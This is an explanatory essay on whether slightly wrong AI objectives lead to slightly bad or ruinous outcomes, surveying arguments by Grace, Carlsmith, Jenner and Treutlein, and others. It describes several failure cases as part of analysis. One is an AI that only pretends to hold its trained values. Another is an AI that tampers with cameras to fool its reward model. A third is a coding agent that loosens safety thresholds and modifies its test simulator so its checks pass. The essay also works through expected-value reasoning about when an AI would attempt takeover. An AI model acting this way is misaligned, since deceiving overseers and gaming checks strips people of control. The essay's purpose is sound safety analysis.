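# Do approximately right objectives lead to approximately good outcomes? The continuity argument about AI values

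## The question and the terms it needs

The continuity argument about AI values is that an AI whose objective is close enough to the right one will produce results close to the best it could have produced. People usually offer it in reply to a well-known argument for catastrophic risk, in which a very capable system with slightly wrong values would create a future worth almost nothing to the people who built it. Both sides can accept that developers have no known procedure for giving a system exactly the values they intend, so some error is likely to remain. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) that this makes the question one of degree. The question is then whether an AI with a nearly right objective will produce a result that is nearly as good as possible.

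The question uses "approximately" twice, first for the distance between two objectives and then for the distance between two outcomes. The dispute is about how these distances are related.

### A junction with four settings

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Each switch sends its train either straight on or onto a turn, so there are four possible settings. The people in charge want both trains to go straight. A needless turn wastes time, and if both trains turn, they collide. The table below shows how the people score each setting, from 0 (the worst imaginable outcome) to 1 (the best), next to two objectives that the system might have instead. The spiked proxy comes from the paper, and the blurred proxy is an added illustration.

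| Setting | True utility | Blurred proxy | Spiked proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn (crash) | 0.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

The *true utility* (U) scores outcomes as the people concerned would score them, by whatever standard an argument assumes. The *proxy* (U′) is an approximation of the true utility that the system optimizes instead. The *choice set* contains the options the optimizer can reach, which here are the four settings. The *argmax* of an objective is the option or options that score highest on it. The argmax is the setting with both trains straight for the true utility, the setting where only train 2 turns for the blurred proxy, and the crash for the spiked proxy.

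*Loss*, also called regret, is the true utility of the best available option minus the true utility of the option that the proxy selects:

loss = U(best available option) − U(option selected by U′)

The blurred proxy therefore leads to a loss of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and the spiked proxy leads to a loss of 0.9 − 0.0 = 0.9, the largest possible at this junction. When a system produces different outputs with different probabilities, researchers compare expected values instead, as *Best-of-Tails* (2026) does when it defines regret for language models.

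Loss is calculated from the true utility alone, so an error in the proxy changes the loss only if it changes which option the system selects. If the blurred proxy gave the crash 0.6 instead of 0.10, the system would still turn train 2 and the loss would still be 0.2. The size of an error also means little until the proxy and the true utility are on a common scale, because multiplying an objective by ten doesn't change which option is selected.

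Which of the two proxies is "slightly wrong" depends on how we measure error. The blurred proxy is off on every setting, but never by more than 0.12, while the spiked proxy is exactly right on three settings out of four. We can measure the largest gap over all options (the uniform error) or the expected gap over some distribution, such as the training data, in which crashes may hardly appear (the average error).

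The loss also depends on the choice set, which grows with capability. If the switch for train 1 is stuck in the straight position, the system can reach only the top two rows of the table. The setting that scores highest on the spiked proxy is then also the best one, so the loss is zero. Repairing the switch raises the loss to 0.9, even though the objective stays the same.

*Optimization strength* is how far selection by the proxy moves choices away from what the system would have chosen without it. Cross and colleagues make this precise with an optimizer that starts from a probability distribution over the options and whose power is set by a number k. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged. As k rises, probability concentrates on the options that score highest. One such rule multiplies each option's starting probability by e^(k × score), then rescales the results to sum to one.

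If the junction's four settings start out equally likely, this rule gives an expected true utility of 0.5 at k = 0. Under the blurred proxy, expected true utility rises to 0.58 at k = 1 and 0.74 at k = 5, peaks at about 0.78 near k = 14, and then falls towards 0.7. The expected proxy score keeps rising throughout. Under the spiked proxy, expected true utility falls from the start, to 0.38 at k = 5 and 0.26 at k = 10, and approaches zero as k increases.

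The rise and fall under the blurred proxy is a small instance of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it. In work on language models, optimization strength usually means how far training has moved a model from its base model, and developers add a penalty to limit that distance. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives an exponential increase in the impact of the proxy's errors as that penalty weakens.

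### From training data to the value of the outcome

The claim that "small errors stay small" can refer to any of three links, and arguments often fail to distinguish them. Learning leads from training data to an objective, choice from the objective to an action, and consequence from the action to the value of the outcome. Each link can be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in its input makes only a small change in its output, or it can have jumps.

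Grace writes d for the distance that learning leaves between the goals developers train for and the goals the system ends up with. Often the learned objective is a *reward model*, a network that learns to score an AI system's outputs and then serves as the proxy in further training. Grace names two things that could make d larger. One is the finite number of training examples, which leaves some misfit between the learned function and its target. The other is a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goal, so that its real goal could be almost anything. In that case, better data need not bring the objective any closer, and she concludes that d would probably be too large. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, also question the target itself, pointing out that a perfect prediction of how people would answer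 every comparison would still not be safe to optimize.

A small change in the reward can reverse the best action even in very simple cases. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives an example in which an agent moves along a line and receives a reward of c times its position x. The agent should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative, so a small change in c makes no difference unless c crosses zero. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves a general version for decisions made step by step, where later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The best achievable value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the reward, but the selected action can switch abruptly wherever several actions tie for best. Xu argues that such ties are common in language models because many chains of reasoning can lead to a correct answer.

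However, a jump in the action need not produce a jump in the loss. Suppose the line runs from −1 to 1, the true c is 0.01, and the proxy's c is −0.01. The agent goes to the wrong end, as far as possible from the best point, but the loss is only 0.01 − (−0.01) = 0.02. The two ends have nearly the same true value, so a small error can reverse their ranking, and choosing the wrong one loses little. Evidence that an AI system's behaviour changes sharply when its reward changes slightly is therefore evidence about its choices, and doesn't establish how much anyone loses.

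Consequence is the link from what a system does to how good the result is, and it can have jumps of its own. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) studies systems that add up rewards over time with no discount for delay (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of step-by-step decisions). In an invented example of such a jump, a courier holds a parcel worth 1 and each day sets out to deliver it with probability p, with no penalty for lateness. The expected total is 1 for any p above zero, even one in a million, because the parcel eventually arrives, but it is 0 at p = 0 because the courier never sets out. The paper locates such jumps at the edge of the space of policies (rules for choosing actions), where some action's probability reaches zero. It also proves that when no reward is negative, the total is continuous at the optimal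 policies. The courier example fits this result because its jump is at p = 0, which is not an optimal policy.

The continuity argument mainly concerns choice and consequence. It assumes that a system's objective is some small distance d from the true utility, and it is about how much loss follows. Whether training gets a system that close is a separate question, and one can accept either claim without the other. Grace defends both, giving separate reasons for thinking that some distance is tolerable and that d may well be small.

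### What continuity guarantees

Loss is continuous at the true utility if, for any tolerance above zero, there is an error size above zero such that every proxy within that error keeps the loss within the tolerance. The error size can depend on the tolerance, and continuity guarantees only that it is above zero, so it may be tiny.

For the junction, we can calculate the threshold from the table. The best setting beats the runner-up by 0.2, so a proxy whose every score is less than 0.1 from the true score must select the best setting, and its loss is zero. The blurred proxy narrowly fails this test, with errors of 0.12 and 0.10 in opposite directions on the top two rows. Someone who had proved continuity without seeing the table would know only that some error size is safe, not whether the proxy's actual error is that small.

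A continuity result also depends on the error measure and the choice set. A proxy that is within the threshold under one measure may be outside it under another, and adding options to the choice set gives the proxy more options it could be wrong about.

Similar caution applies to proofs that continuity fails. Cross and colleagues show that some quite strict limits on the disagreement between a proxy and the true utility still allow proxies that lead to the worst possible outcome. They state explicitly that they prove only that such proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require assumptions about which objectives training tends to find, and their model does not include any.

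### Two standards for a good outcome

The tolerance depends on what one wants from the outcome. Some people in this dispute ask only that there be no catastrophe, while others want a result close to the best possible. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines both standards. It defines an existential catastrophe as a future of near-zero value, and the "best feasible" future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is near-best if it has at least 90% of the best feasible future's value, and mostly great if it has at least 50%. The paper defines these percentages using gambles. For example, a future has half the value of the best feasible one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of the best feasible future or near-term extinction.

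On these proportions, with the crash set at zero, the blurred proxy's outcome at the junction has 0.7/0.9, or about 78%, of the best available value. This is far from catastrophic and would count as mostly great, but not near-best.

The gap between the standards can be far wider for the long-run future. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a world of a hundred billion happy and free people with hardly any suffering or conflict, which few would call a catastrophe. Yet if value grows with the number of flourishing lives, a civilization that filled a galaxy could be billions of times more valuable, and the happy world would fall short of nearly all the value that was possible. A continuity argument may therefore succeed at a tolerance that only rules out catastrophe but fail at the tighter tolerance that a near-best future requires.

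Grace uses both standards. She disputes the conclusion that the outcome would be about as bad as an empty universe, which concerns catastrophe. But in one passage she imagines AI systems creating a world about as good as the best possible utopia by her own values, which is a much stronger claim. Elsewhere she uses a baseline, asking whether an AI's values would do worse than those of whichever humans would otherwise have shaped the future. How demanding this comparison is depends on how good one expects the human future to be.

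### How the dispute developed

The modern discussion goes back to *Value is Fragile*, in which Yudkowsky (2009) wrote that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. His examples were minds with nearly all of human value but one part missing, such as the dislike of repetition, though he allowed that not every such omission would be ruinous. In 2020 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a mathematical model of objectives that leave out an *attribute*, something the true utility depends on. Grace questioned this line of thought in August 2022, arguing that removing a component of value differs in kind from disturbing it slightly. Jenner and Treutlein replied that the errors to expect from training are not slight in the relevant sense. In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) tried to separate several claims that the word "fragile"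 had covered. *Value fragility* now commonly means the claim that intense optimization for slightly wrong values leads to a future with little value by the right ones. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* revived the argument. Carlsmith (2025) responded in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, agreeing that even minor flaws could matter in systems that pursue long-term goals extremely hard, but denying that anyone needs to build such systems. In August 2026 Cross and colleagues published several models, one of which extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to objectives that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates.

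## The case that small errors in values cost little

Grace's version of the continuity argument comes from a longer list of gaps she saw in the case for existential risk from AI. It challenges the step from imperfect values to a future about as bad as an empty universe. Set out as premises, it is roughly this:

1. Acceptable values form a region, not a single point. Humans would probably still differ somewhat after any amount of reflection, and even one person could end up in different places depending on how the reflection went.
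2. Training an AI to have human-like goals leaves its values at some distance d from the target.
3. Because the acceptable region has some size, d need not be zero for the outcome to be acceptable.
4. More training data makes d smaller, and developers could probably make machine learning more accurate than the process by which people learn their values.
5. Imperfect alignment therefore doesn't imply doom. The question is whether d is small enough, and nobody knows how small that is.

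"Acceptable" here means no worse in expectation than Grace's baseline, a future shaped largely by other people's values. She allows that an acceptable outcome could still be a huge loss for someone who would get a far better future from their own values than from another human's, and who had expected to control some small part of it. But she doubts that these conditions hold, and thinks that anyone who believes they do has a problem that isn't specific to AI.

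If she is right, she adds, the world might contain many superintelligent systems, none with exactly the goals its developers trained for. Someone who heard only about a system's intentions couldn't guess whether it was an AI or a human. Events would move much faster than before, but not obviously in a direction that people like less.

How reassuring premise 4 is depends on the source of the error. If the error comes from having too few examples, then in many standard statistical problems it falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so halving it takes four times the data. If the examples share a flaw, for instance because raters consistently prefer a confident answer to a correct one, collecting more of them doesn't remove it. Grace's remark about data applies to errors from too few examples, and developers would have to deal with shared flaws in some other way.

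### Agents that incentives keep in line

Grace adds a larger region, containing agents whose values we wouldn't choose but whose circumstances give them reason to behave well enough. Human society relies on this a lot. Even particularly evil people mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable when it isn't in their interests. She expects the region to be smaller for more capable creatures, such as advanced AIs, but still to exist.

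The philosopher William MacAskill, co-author of *No Easy Eutopia*, gave an extreme example in his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A superintelligence that wants only paperclips might still be safe if it is risk-averse and can make deals with people. Bensinger disputes this in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Soares all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

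To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose the AI's utility is the square root of the resources it receives. A successful takeover would bring it 1,000,000 units, for a utility of 1,000, and a failed one would bring nothing. People offer it a guaranteed 250,000 units, for a utility of 500. The AI should accept if it thinks a takeover has less than a 50% chance of success. With the same offer, an AI that valued resources in direct proportion would attempt a takeover at any chance above 25%. A more risk-averse AI needs a smaller offer. If its utility is the tenth root of its resources, 1,000 units would keep the threshold at about 50%.

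Bensinger objects that taking control is sometimes the less risky option. An AI that leaves humans in charge has to worry about what they will do, including whether they will build another AI that endangers it, and a more capable AI has more ways to take over. If the AI thinks there is only a 60% chance that people will honour the offer, the threshold for attempting a takeover drops from 50% to 30%. If it thinks a takeover has a 90% chance of success, it rejects even the guaranteed offer. Bensinger also expects that an AI would stop keeping its promises once it could safely break them.

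So incentives can make up for a very large d, but only while the AI has more to gain from cooperating. They are a source of safety separate from accurate values, and greater capability may remove it.

### A disastrous near neighbour

Grace then challenges readers to describe a utility function that is close enough to a human one for an AI to have it after a lot of training, and yet would be an absolute disaster. She suggests a few candidates herself. The AI might have a slightly different concept of justice, or value satisfaction a little more relative to joy than it should. Or it might notice how much people leave undone, conclude that they want the world kept much as it is, and crush any effort to improve it.

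Her first two candidates are small changes to a concept or a weight, and it isn't obvious why either would ruin the future. The AI that protects the status quo is a better answer to the challenge. Its theory could fit nearly everything it has observed, because people did leave most things alone. The mistake would become serious only when someone tried to change something and the AI had the power to stop them. But it is unclear whether training would produce this mistake, since people also talk constantly about what they would like to change, and an AI would learn from that too.

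An answer has to meet both parts of the challenge. The spiked proxy in the railway junction example is certainly a disaster, but the example gives no reason to think that training would produce such a proxy.

Grace offers the lack of examples only as minor additional evidence, which seems right, because a neural network's errors may not be ones that a person could put into words. Two goals that sound almost the same in English may be far apart in the network's internal representation, and vice versa. Failing to describe a slightly wrong goal that would be disastrous is therefore better evidence about which errors come easily to mind than about which errors training makes.

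*Formalizing the fragility of values* takes a position between the two camps. It grants that small changes usually have small effects, because if the true utility is a smooth hill with one peak, shifting the peak slightly moves the chosen option slightly and loses little utility. Suppose the true utility of choosing a number x is −(x − 3)², which is highest at 3, and the proxy puts the peak at 3.1. The optimizer picks 3.1 and the loss is 0.1² = 0.01. Because the loss is the square of the error, an error one tenth as large would produce one hundredth of the loss.

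Human values may not have this shape, though. The project's authors believe that a non-trivial fraction of the approximations that would end up in AI systems would lead to catastrophe under a plausible amount of optimization, and that another non-trivial fraction would lead to a good outcome. They state this as a belief, not a result. If they are right, we can learn very little from a single example of a ruinous or harmless neighbour. We would need to know how often training produces each kind.

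### The exception for systems that pretend

Grace makes one large exception: d could be anything for a system that only pretends to have the trained values. She calls this a "misaligned mesaoptimizer". A mesa-optimizer is a learned system that itself optimizes for something, possibly not what its training rewarded. If developers avoid creating misaligned ones, she finds it plausible that d is very small.

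The exception limits how much the rest of the argument can reassure anyone. Let p be the probability that training produces a pretender, and q the probability that a system which isn't pretending has values outside the acceptable region. If a pretender's values always fall outside the region, and incentives don't restrain it, the overall probability of unacceptable values is

p + (1 − p)q.

With p at 10% and q at 1%, the total is 10.9%. If better data cut q to 0.1%, the total would fall only to about 10.1%. These numbers are invented, but reducing q makes little difference to the total whenever p is much larger than q. Someone could accept everything Grace says about honest learning and still think the risk is high, because they think pretending is likely.

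Some optimists point out that language models give thoughtful and law-abiding answers to moral questions, including strange thought experiments that are unlikely to have appeared in their training data. This is good evidence that the models have learned a lot about what people value, but weaker evidence that they will act on those values when they have other options, because a capable model that was only pretending to share them would give the same answers.

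### Later versions of the view

Yudkowsky and Soares's book prompted several restatements of the argument. In his review, MacAskill described current AIs as imperfectly aligned but not catastrophically misaligned, which is close to Grace's point that d need not be zero. In a comment under Bensinger's reply, he called the risk of AI takeover high but not extremely high, giving 1% to 40% as an example, and said he had elsewhere put the risk from AI at 1% to 10%. He agreed that present work on alignment might be insufficient, but he couldn't see how anyone could be confident enough of this to conclude that only a global moratorium would make a meaningful difference.

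MacAskill is not generally optimistic about the future. In the same comment, he says he expects people to get it wrong even if alignment goes fine. These views do not conflict, given the two standards for a good outcome that he and Moorhouse defined.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he extended the graded view to cases where alignment fails, arguing that even a failed attempt to instil good values can be worth something. He suggested that the character developers aim for might affect whether a misaligned AI tries to make deals with people or take over, and how valuable the future is if it does take over.

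Another review, *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* (IABIED stands for the book's title), objects to the claim that we can't trust any AI until we solve the alignment problem. It argues that there are many possible kinds of AI and many ways to find out what we can trust each one to do, much as we can trust a human in many contexts. The review also suggests that developers are close to being able to implement corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction, and that the largest obstacle is observing how corrigible a system is.

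Corrigibility would strengthen the continuity argument because people could keep reducing an error in the system's values after training. If each round of correction halves the remaining error, an error of 0.12 falls below 0.004 after five rounds. This works only if people notice the error and the system is corrigible enough to let them fix it.

Other critics focus on the evidence about training. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers almost no empirical research to support its case. This doesn't refute the book, because an argument about systems that don't exist yet can't rest entirely on observation. The complaint has more force against claims about what training does to a system's goals, which researchers can study in existing systems. Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* also disputes how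 difficult alignment is.

Someone can think that AI can learn human values well and still expect things to go badly. John Pressman, for example, holds that researchers have "solved the human values loading problem" but agrees that the world is still on track to fail badly, according to *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a survey of the book's reviews. The survey's author thinks Pressman greatly overstates his case.

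The book's defenders accept part of Grace's argument. Bensinger agrees that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, and he quotes Yudkowsky as asking only for good reason to believe that a powerful AI will not kill literally everyone. So neither claims that d must be zero. Yudkowsky says the book puts little weight on his older argument about fragile value because current technology is too poor to produce "that kind of close miss", which is a claim about the size of d. Bensinger's main worry is that as an AI finds new and better options, goals that once coincided with good results may stop doing so. This is an objection to continuity, because it concerns what happens to a given error as the choice set grows.

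### Which premises do the work

Premises 2 and 4 are empirical claims about what training does. Experiments can provide evidence about them, although pretending would make the results hard to interpret. Premise 1 combines a fact about how much human values vary with a judgment about which variation is acceptable. Premise 3, the continuity premise, is somewhat weaker than full continuity, because Grace needs a safe error size for only one tolerance, the one set by what counts as "acceptable".

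Premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 1, because a region can be large without having any thickness. A sheet of paper extends a long way in two directions, but a point just above it is not on it. If human values vary in some respects and an AI's errors lie in others, the AI could be very close to the human region and still outside it. It might do no harm there, but we can't infer that from the size of the region.

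If premise 3 failed and everything else held, there would be no error size below which every set of values is safe. Some values extremely close to the target would have unacceptable results, but others just as close might be harmless, so imperfection alone still wouldn't imply doom. Grace's criticism of the original argument would still hold, as would her point about incentives, which doesn't depend on closeness. But developers could no longer rely on making d smaller, and would have to know which errors their training tends to produce.

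If premise 3 is true, there is a safe distance r such that any AI with d below r has acceptable values, though r may be tiny. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* tries to work out how strict a guarantee of similarity must be to rule out every AI with catastrophic values. The answer depends on the true values as well as the guarantee.

The value of r may also change, because a more capable AI has more options to choose from. If this halved r while d fell only in proportion to 1/√n, developers would need four times as much data to keep the same margin.

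## The case that slightly wrong values can be ruinous

Besides his examples of minds that lack one part of human value, Yudkowsky makes a more general claim, which Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism*. If someone began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, he expects that the value an AI created from it would fall off rapidly.

### Small changes to a description

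This claim is about the distance between two descriptions, which can be very different from the distance between the objectives they describe. A thousand-byte description has 8,000 bits, and the effect of flipping one depends on which bit it is. If one byte stores the weight on friendship as a whole number from 0 to 255, flipping its last bit changes the weight by 1, while flipping its first bit changes it by 128. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the extreme case, a minus sign in front of the whole specification. That is essentially a one-bit change, but an AI that optimized the result would seek the worst outcome available. If true utility runs from −1 to 1, the minus sign changes the best outcome's score from 1 to −1, so the uniform error is 2, the largest possible.

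Leaving out a single value can also be ruinous. *On the fragility of values* describes a hypothetical utility function with a hundred components, including friendship, love and autonomy. Its value equals that of the lowest component, so none can be sacrificed for the others. If the programmers forget autonomy, an AI can achieve a high proxy score by raising the other ninety-nine components while autonomy, and therefore true utility, falls to zero. The post concludes that values are fragile while people are defining them, but reasonably robust once they are in the code.

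The mutation claim and the continuity argument are compatible, because a small edit can produce a large uniform error. The mutation claim is relevant to AI only if errors in trained objectives resemble random edits to a text, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Training would quickly correct a flipped sign, because nearly every example would receive the wrong score, but it is much less likely to correct an error that affects no ordinary example.

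### What value fragility claims

Carlsmith describes value fragility as a claim about any two agents whose values still differ slightly after both have thought them through. The claim is that a future optimized very intensely for one agent's values will, by default, have quite low value by the other agent's values.

He separates this from the question of whether reflection, meaning examining one's desires and convictions and deciding which to endorse, leads different agents to the same values. Agents that start with slightly different psychologies might still disagree after reflecting, or a wide range of starting points might converge. Value could be fragile in either case. If reflection converges, an AI with slightly wrong values might correct the error itself, and fragility would do no damage. If reflection doesn't converge but value isn't fragile, the AI would keep its slightly different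 values and little would be lost. The danger arises when value is fragile and reflection doesn't converge.

According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky doubts convergence because false beliefs can be corrected when they lead to wrong predictions, but values get no such correction. A utility function can fit every familiar case and diverge elsewhere without producing a wrong prediction. An AI that resolved the conflicts among its desires could therefore settle on any of many consistent sets of values, depending on details of where it started.

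*Extremal Goodhart*, a version of Goodhart's law, is the closest thing to a formal argument for value fragility that Carlsmith has seen. A proxy may track true utility well within a limited range of options, but intense optimization searches a far larger range, where the correlation may disappear. If it does, a very high proxy score provides no information about true utility, and the selected option is, in expectation, about as good as a random one.

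Suppose an AI chooses whichever option has the highest proxy score. The proxy scores familiar options correctly, and the best of them is worth 0.9. Unfamiliar options get scores drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, unrelated to their true utility, which averages 0.01. With one unfamiliar option, there is a 10% chance that its score exceeds 0.9. With fifty, the chance that at least one does is over 99%, and in that case the AI chooses an option with an expected true utility of 0.01.

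The example simply assumes that the proxy fails on unfamiliar options. If the proxy were within 0.05 of the true utility on those too, adding more of them could never produce a loss above 0.1. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, and he thinks its supporters need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down.

He also warns against always picturing AIs that want paperclips, because those values differ more than slightly from human ones. A fairer test is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. He finds it much less clear how much optimization it would take before that AI's behaviour diverged radically from what people want.

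Value fragility could also affect whether an AI tries to take control. Where takeover would be extremely easy, Carlsmith thinks the basic argument for expecting it doesn't depend on value fragility. Where takeover might fail, fragility matters because a future run by people could also have little value by the AI's standards. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI and a failed one is worth 0. If the AI values a future under human control at 0.9, it should attempt a takeover only when the chance of success exceeds 90%. If it values that future at 0.05, any chance above 5% is enough. Fragility in both directions would weaken the incentives that Grace and MacAskill hope could restrain an AI with the wrong values.

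Grace describes many superintelligent systems, none with exactly the intended goals. Carlsmith notes that many people have the intuition that dividing power among such systems would help, but he hasn't found a very strong argument for it. Sophisticated agents might bargain with one another until they acted like a single agent with merged values, and those values could still differ from what anyone else wants.

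### Nearly right in most cases and very wrong in a few

Jenner and Treutlein accept part of Grace's argument. They agree that if the proxy is within ε of the true utility in every state, the loss is at most 2ε, and that human values are not fragile to errors of that kind. But they expect a different kind of error, where a trained objective could be close to perfect in simple situations that people understand easily and completely wrong in some others.

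Their main example comes from a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. In it, an AI tampers with all the sensors people use to check on it, so people wrongly believe things are fine. The table gives an invented version, in which an AI guards a warehouse and a reward model scores the camera footage.

| What happens | What the footage shows | True utility | Proxy | Share of training examples |
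|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goods are safe | Full shelves | 1 | 1 | About 90% |
| Theft, cameras working | Empty shelves | 0 | 0 | About 10% |
| Theft, cameras tampered with | Full shelves | 0 | 1 | One in a million |

The average error over the training examples is one in a million, but the uniform error is 1. Suppose honest guarding protects the goods 95% of the time, while tampering always produces perfect footage and leaves the goods to be stolen. Honest guarding has an expected proxy score of 0.95 and tampering scores 1, so an AI that optimizes the proxy will tamper, resulting in a loss of 0.95.

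A better reward model can't fix this as long as its only input is the footage. The first and third rows have the same footage, so it must give them the same score. Their true utilities are 1 and 0, so any shared score is wrong by at least 0.5 on one of them. At an error of 0.5, the bound on the loss is 1, the whole range of the scale, so it guarantees nothing. If the raters also see only the footage, their ratings share a flaw that more data can't remove. This is why Jenner and Treutlein think the finite number of training examples, which Grace emphasizes, is probably not the hardest part of the problem.

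Their general worry is that training selects for what looks good to people, when it should select for what people would approve of if they knew more and had longer to think. An AI might understand the difference perfectly, but Jenner and Treutlein point out that this wouldn't help unless developers could get the system to act on its best understanding of what people want instead of the proxy it learned.

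The tampering example answers Grace's challenge to describe a disastrous near neighbour of human values better than the spiked proxy does. It is disastrous if enough depends on the sensors, and there is a reason to expect training to produce it. But a flawed reward doesn't necessarily produce a flawed AI. Keeping the goods safe and producing reassuring footage earn the same reward in almost every training example, so the examples don't determine which one the system will learn to pursue. Jenner and Treutlein acknowledge that a trained system probably won't simply optimize its reward, and that things might turn out fine for this reason.

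The flaw also does no damage until the system can tamper with the sensors. Jenner and Treutlein expect this to happen because people will want AI systems to achieve ever harder things. Driving a car from one place to another requires no new strategy, but reliably preventing all diseases, which nobody can do today, would require new ones. They expect most of those strategies to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. They think it should be possible to build systems that avoid such steps, but that nobody yet knows how to do so for sufficiently difficult objectives.

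Developers might still find the problem by trial and error and fix it before it became serious. Jenner and Treutlein consider it quite likely that this process would fail too soon, though they call it a potential crux. Tampering is especially hard to handle by trial and error, because the system has altered the evidence that would alert developers to the failure.

### How much information a safe objective needs

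Jenner and Treutlein describe one way an objective could be badly wrong in a few cases. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much information an objective would need to avoid all such failures. They study objectives that score only outcomes, which they call consequentialist. Training an AI to imitate human actions doesn't fit this definition because it evaluates the actions themselves. Scoring outcomes is attractive because a developer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

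One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective counts power outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. The code might now fail the tests, so the agent modifies the simulator too. The outage count falls and the tests pass, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. Developers could patch this failure once they identified it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

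They define catastrophe by means of two baselines:

- The *contemporary value* is the best expected true utility of any policy chosen without information about the environment or about what people want. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but benign.
- The *primordial value* is the best expected true utility when a very capable AI optimizes an objective that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. On a scale from −1 to 1, the paper takes this value to be near zero.

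An AI's performance is catastrophic if its expected true utility is below a safety threshold that lies between these baselines. The threshold's lower limit, called the baseline term, is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of true utility in the primordial case.

This definition of catastrophe is broad. If the contemporary value is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, an AI with an expected true utility of 0.45 counts as catastrophic, even though the world might be only moderately worse than if the AI had done nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill's existential catastrophe, a future of near-zero value, is much worse.

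Theorem 1 of the paper gives the least information about the true utility that a proxy must carry for a fully optimizing AI to reach the threshold:

information ≥ (1 / attainability) × D(threshold ‖ baseline term)

The information is measured in bits, and the designers must send at least about this many, for example as a set of human choices between outcomes. The attainability of an outcome is the probability that a capable AI aiming for it would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the attainability of the easiest outcome to reach. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

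D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

For a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, this is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits.

If the attainability is 1/1,000, the proxy must carry at least 1,000 × 2.33, or about 2,330 bits.

The bound grows as outcomes become harder to attain because the designers fix the objective before anyone knows what the AI will be able to reach. Marklund and colleagues show this with a simplified case in which each outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose the outcomes fall into 1,000 groups, and only one group, unknown in advance, will turn out to be reachable. The AI will pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. The proxy therefore needs to rank a safe outcome first in many groups, since any of them might be the reachable one. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, identifying a safe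 one takes about 6.6 bits. A threshold of 0.5 requires success in only half the groups, which lowers the average to about 2.3 bits per group. With a million groups, the average stays the same, so the total number of bits is a thousand times larger.

These numbers don't by themselves make a safe objective look impossible. 2,330 bits is less than 300 bytes, which is shorter than many paragraphs. Even an attainability of one in a billion gives only about 290 megabytes. Developers train large language models on far more text than that, although only some of that text is informative about what people value. The baseline term enters through a logarithm, so lowering it from 0.01 to one in a trillion raises D only from 2.3 to about 19 bits.

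For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures. An outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They say that specifying one might take terabytes and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of them. But D reflects the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far less than a full description of one. D would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare. The attainability factor could still make the bound enormous, since an AI can hardly ever bring about one exact record. How much this matters depends on whether two slightly different records count as separate facts about what people want.

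### Whether similar outcomes have similar value

Theorem 1 assumes that the true utilities of different outcomes are independent random draws from the same distribution. So learning that one outcome is good provides no information about any other, even one that differs only in the timestamp of a single log entry.

The continuity argument usually relies on the opposite assumption, that similar outcomes have similar value. The smooth hill from *Formalizing the fragility of values*, where the true utility of a number x is −(x − 3)², shows the difference this makes. If x can be anywhere between 0 and 10 and the designers know the hill's shape, they only need to communicate where the peak is, and six bits are enough to place it within 0.1. Those six bits also rank every other option, so the designers don't need a separate plan for when some options are unreachable. Dividing the line into a million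 options instead of a thousand takes no more information.

Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove Theorem 2, which allows some generalization. It assumes that outcomes belong to known cells, that all outcomes in a cell have the same value, and that the values of different cells are independent. The formula is the same, except that attainability is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a cell. Records that differ only in a timestamp can share a cell, so the AI needs to learn their value only once.

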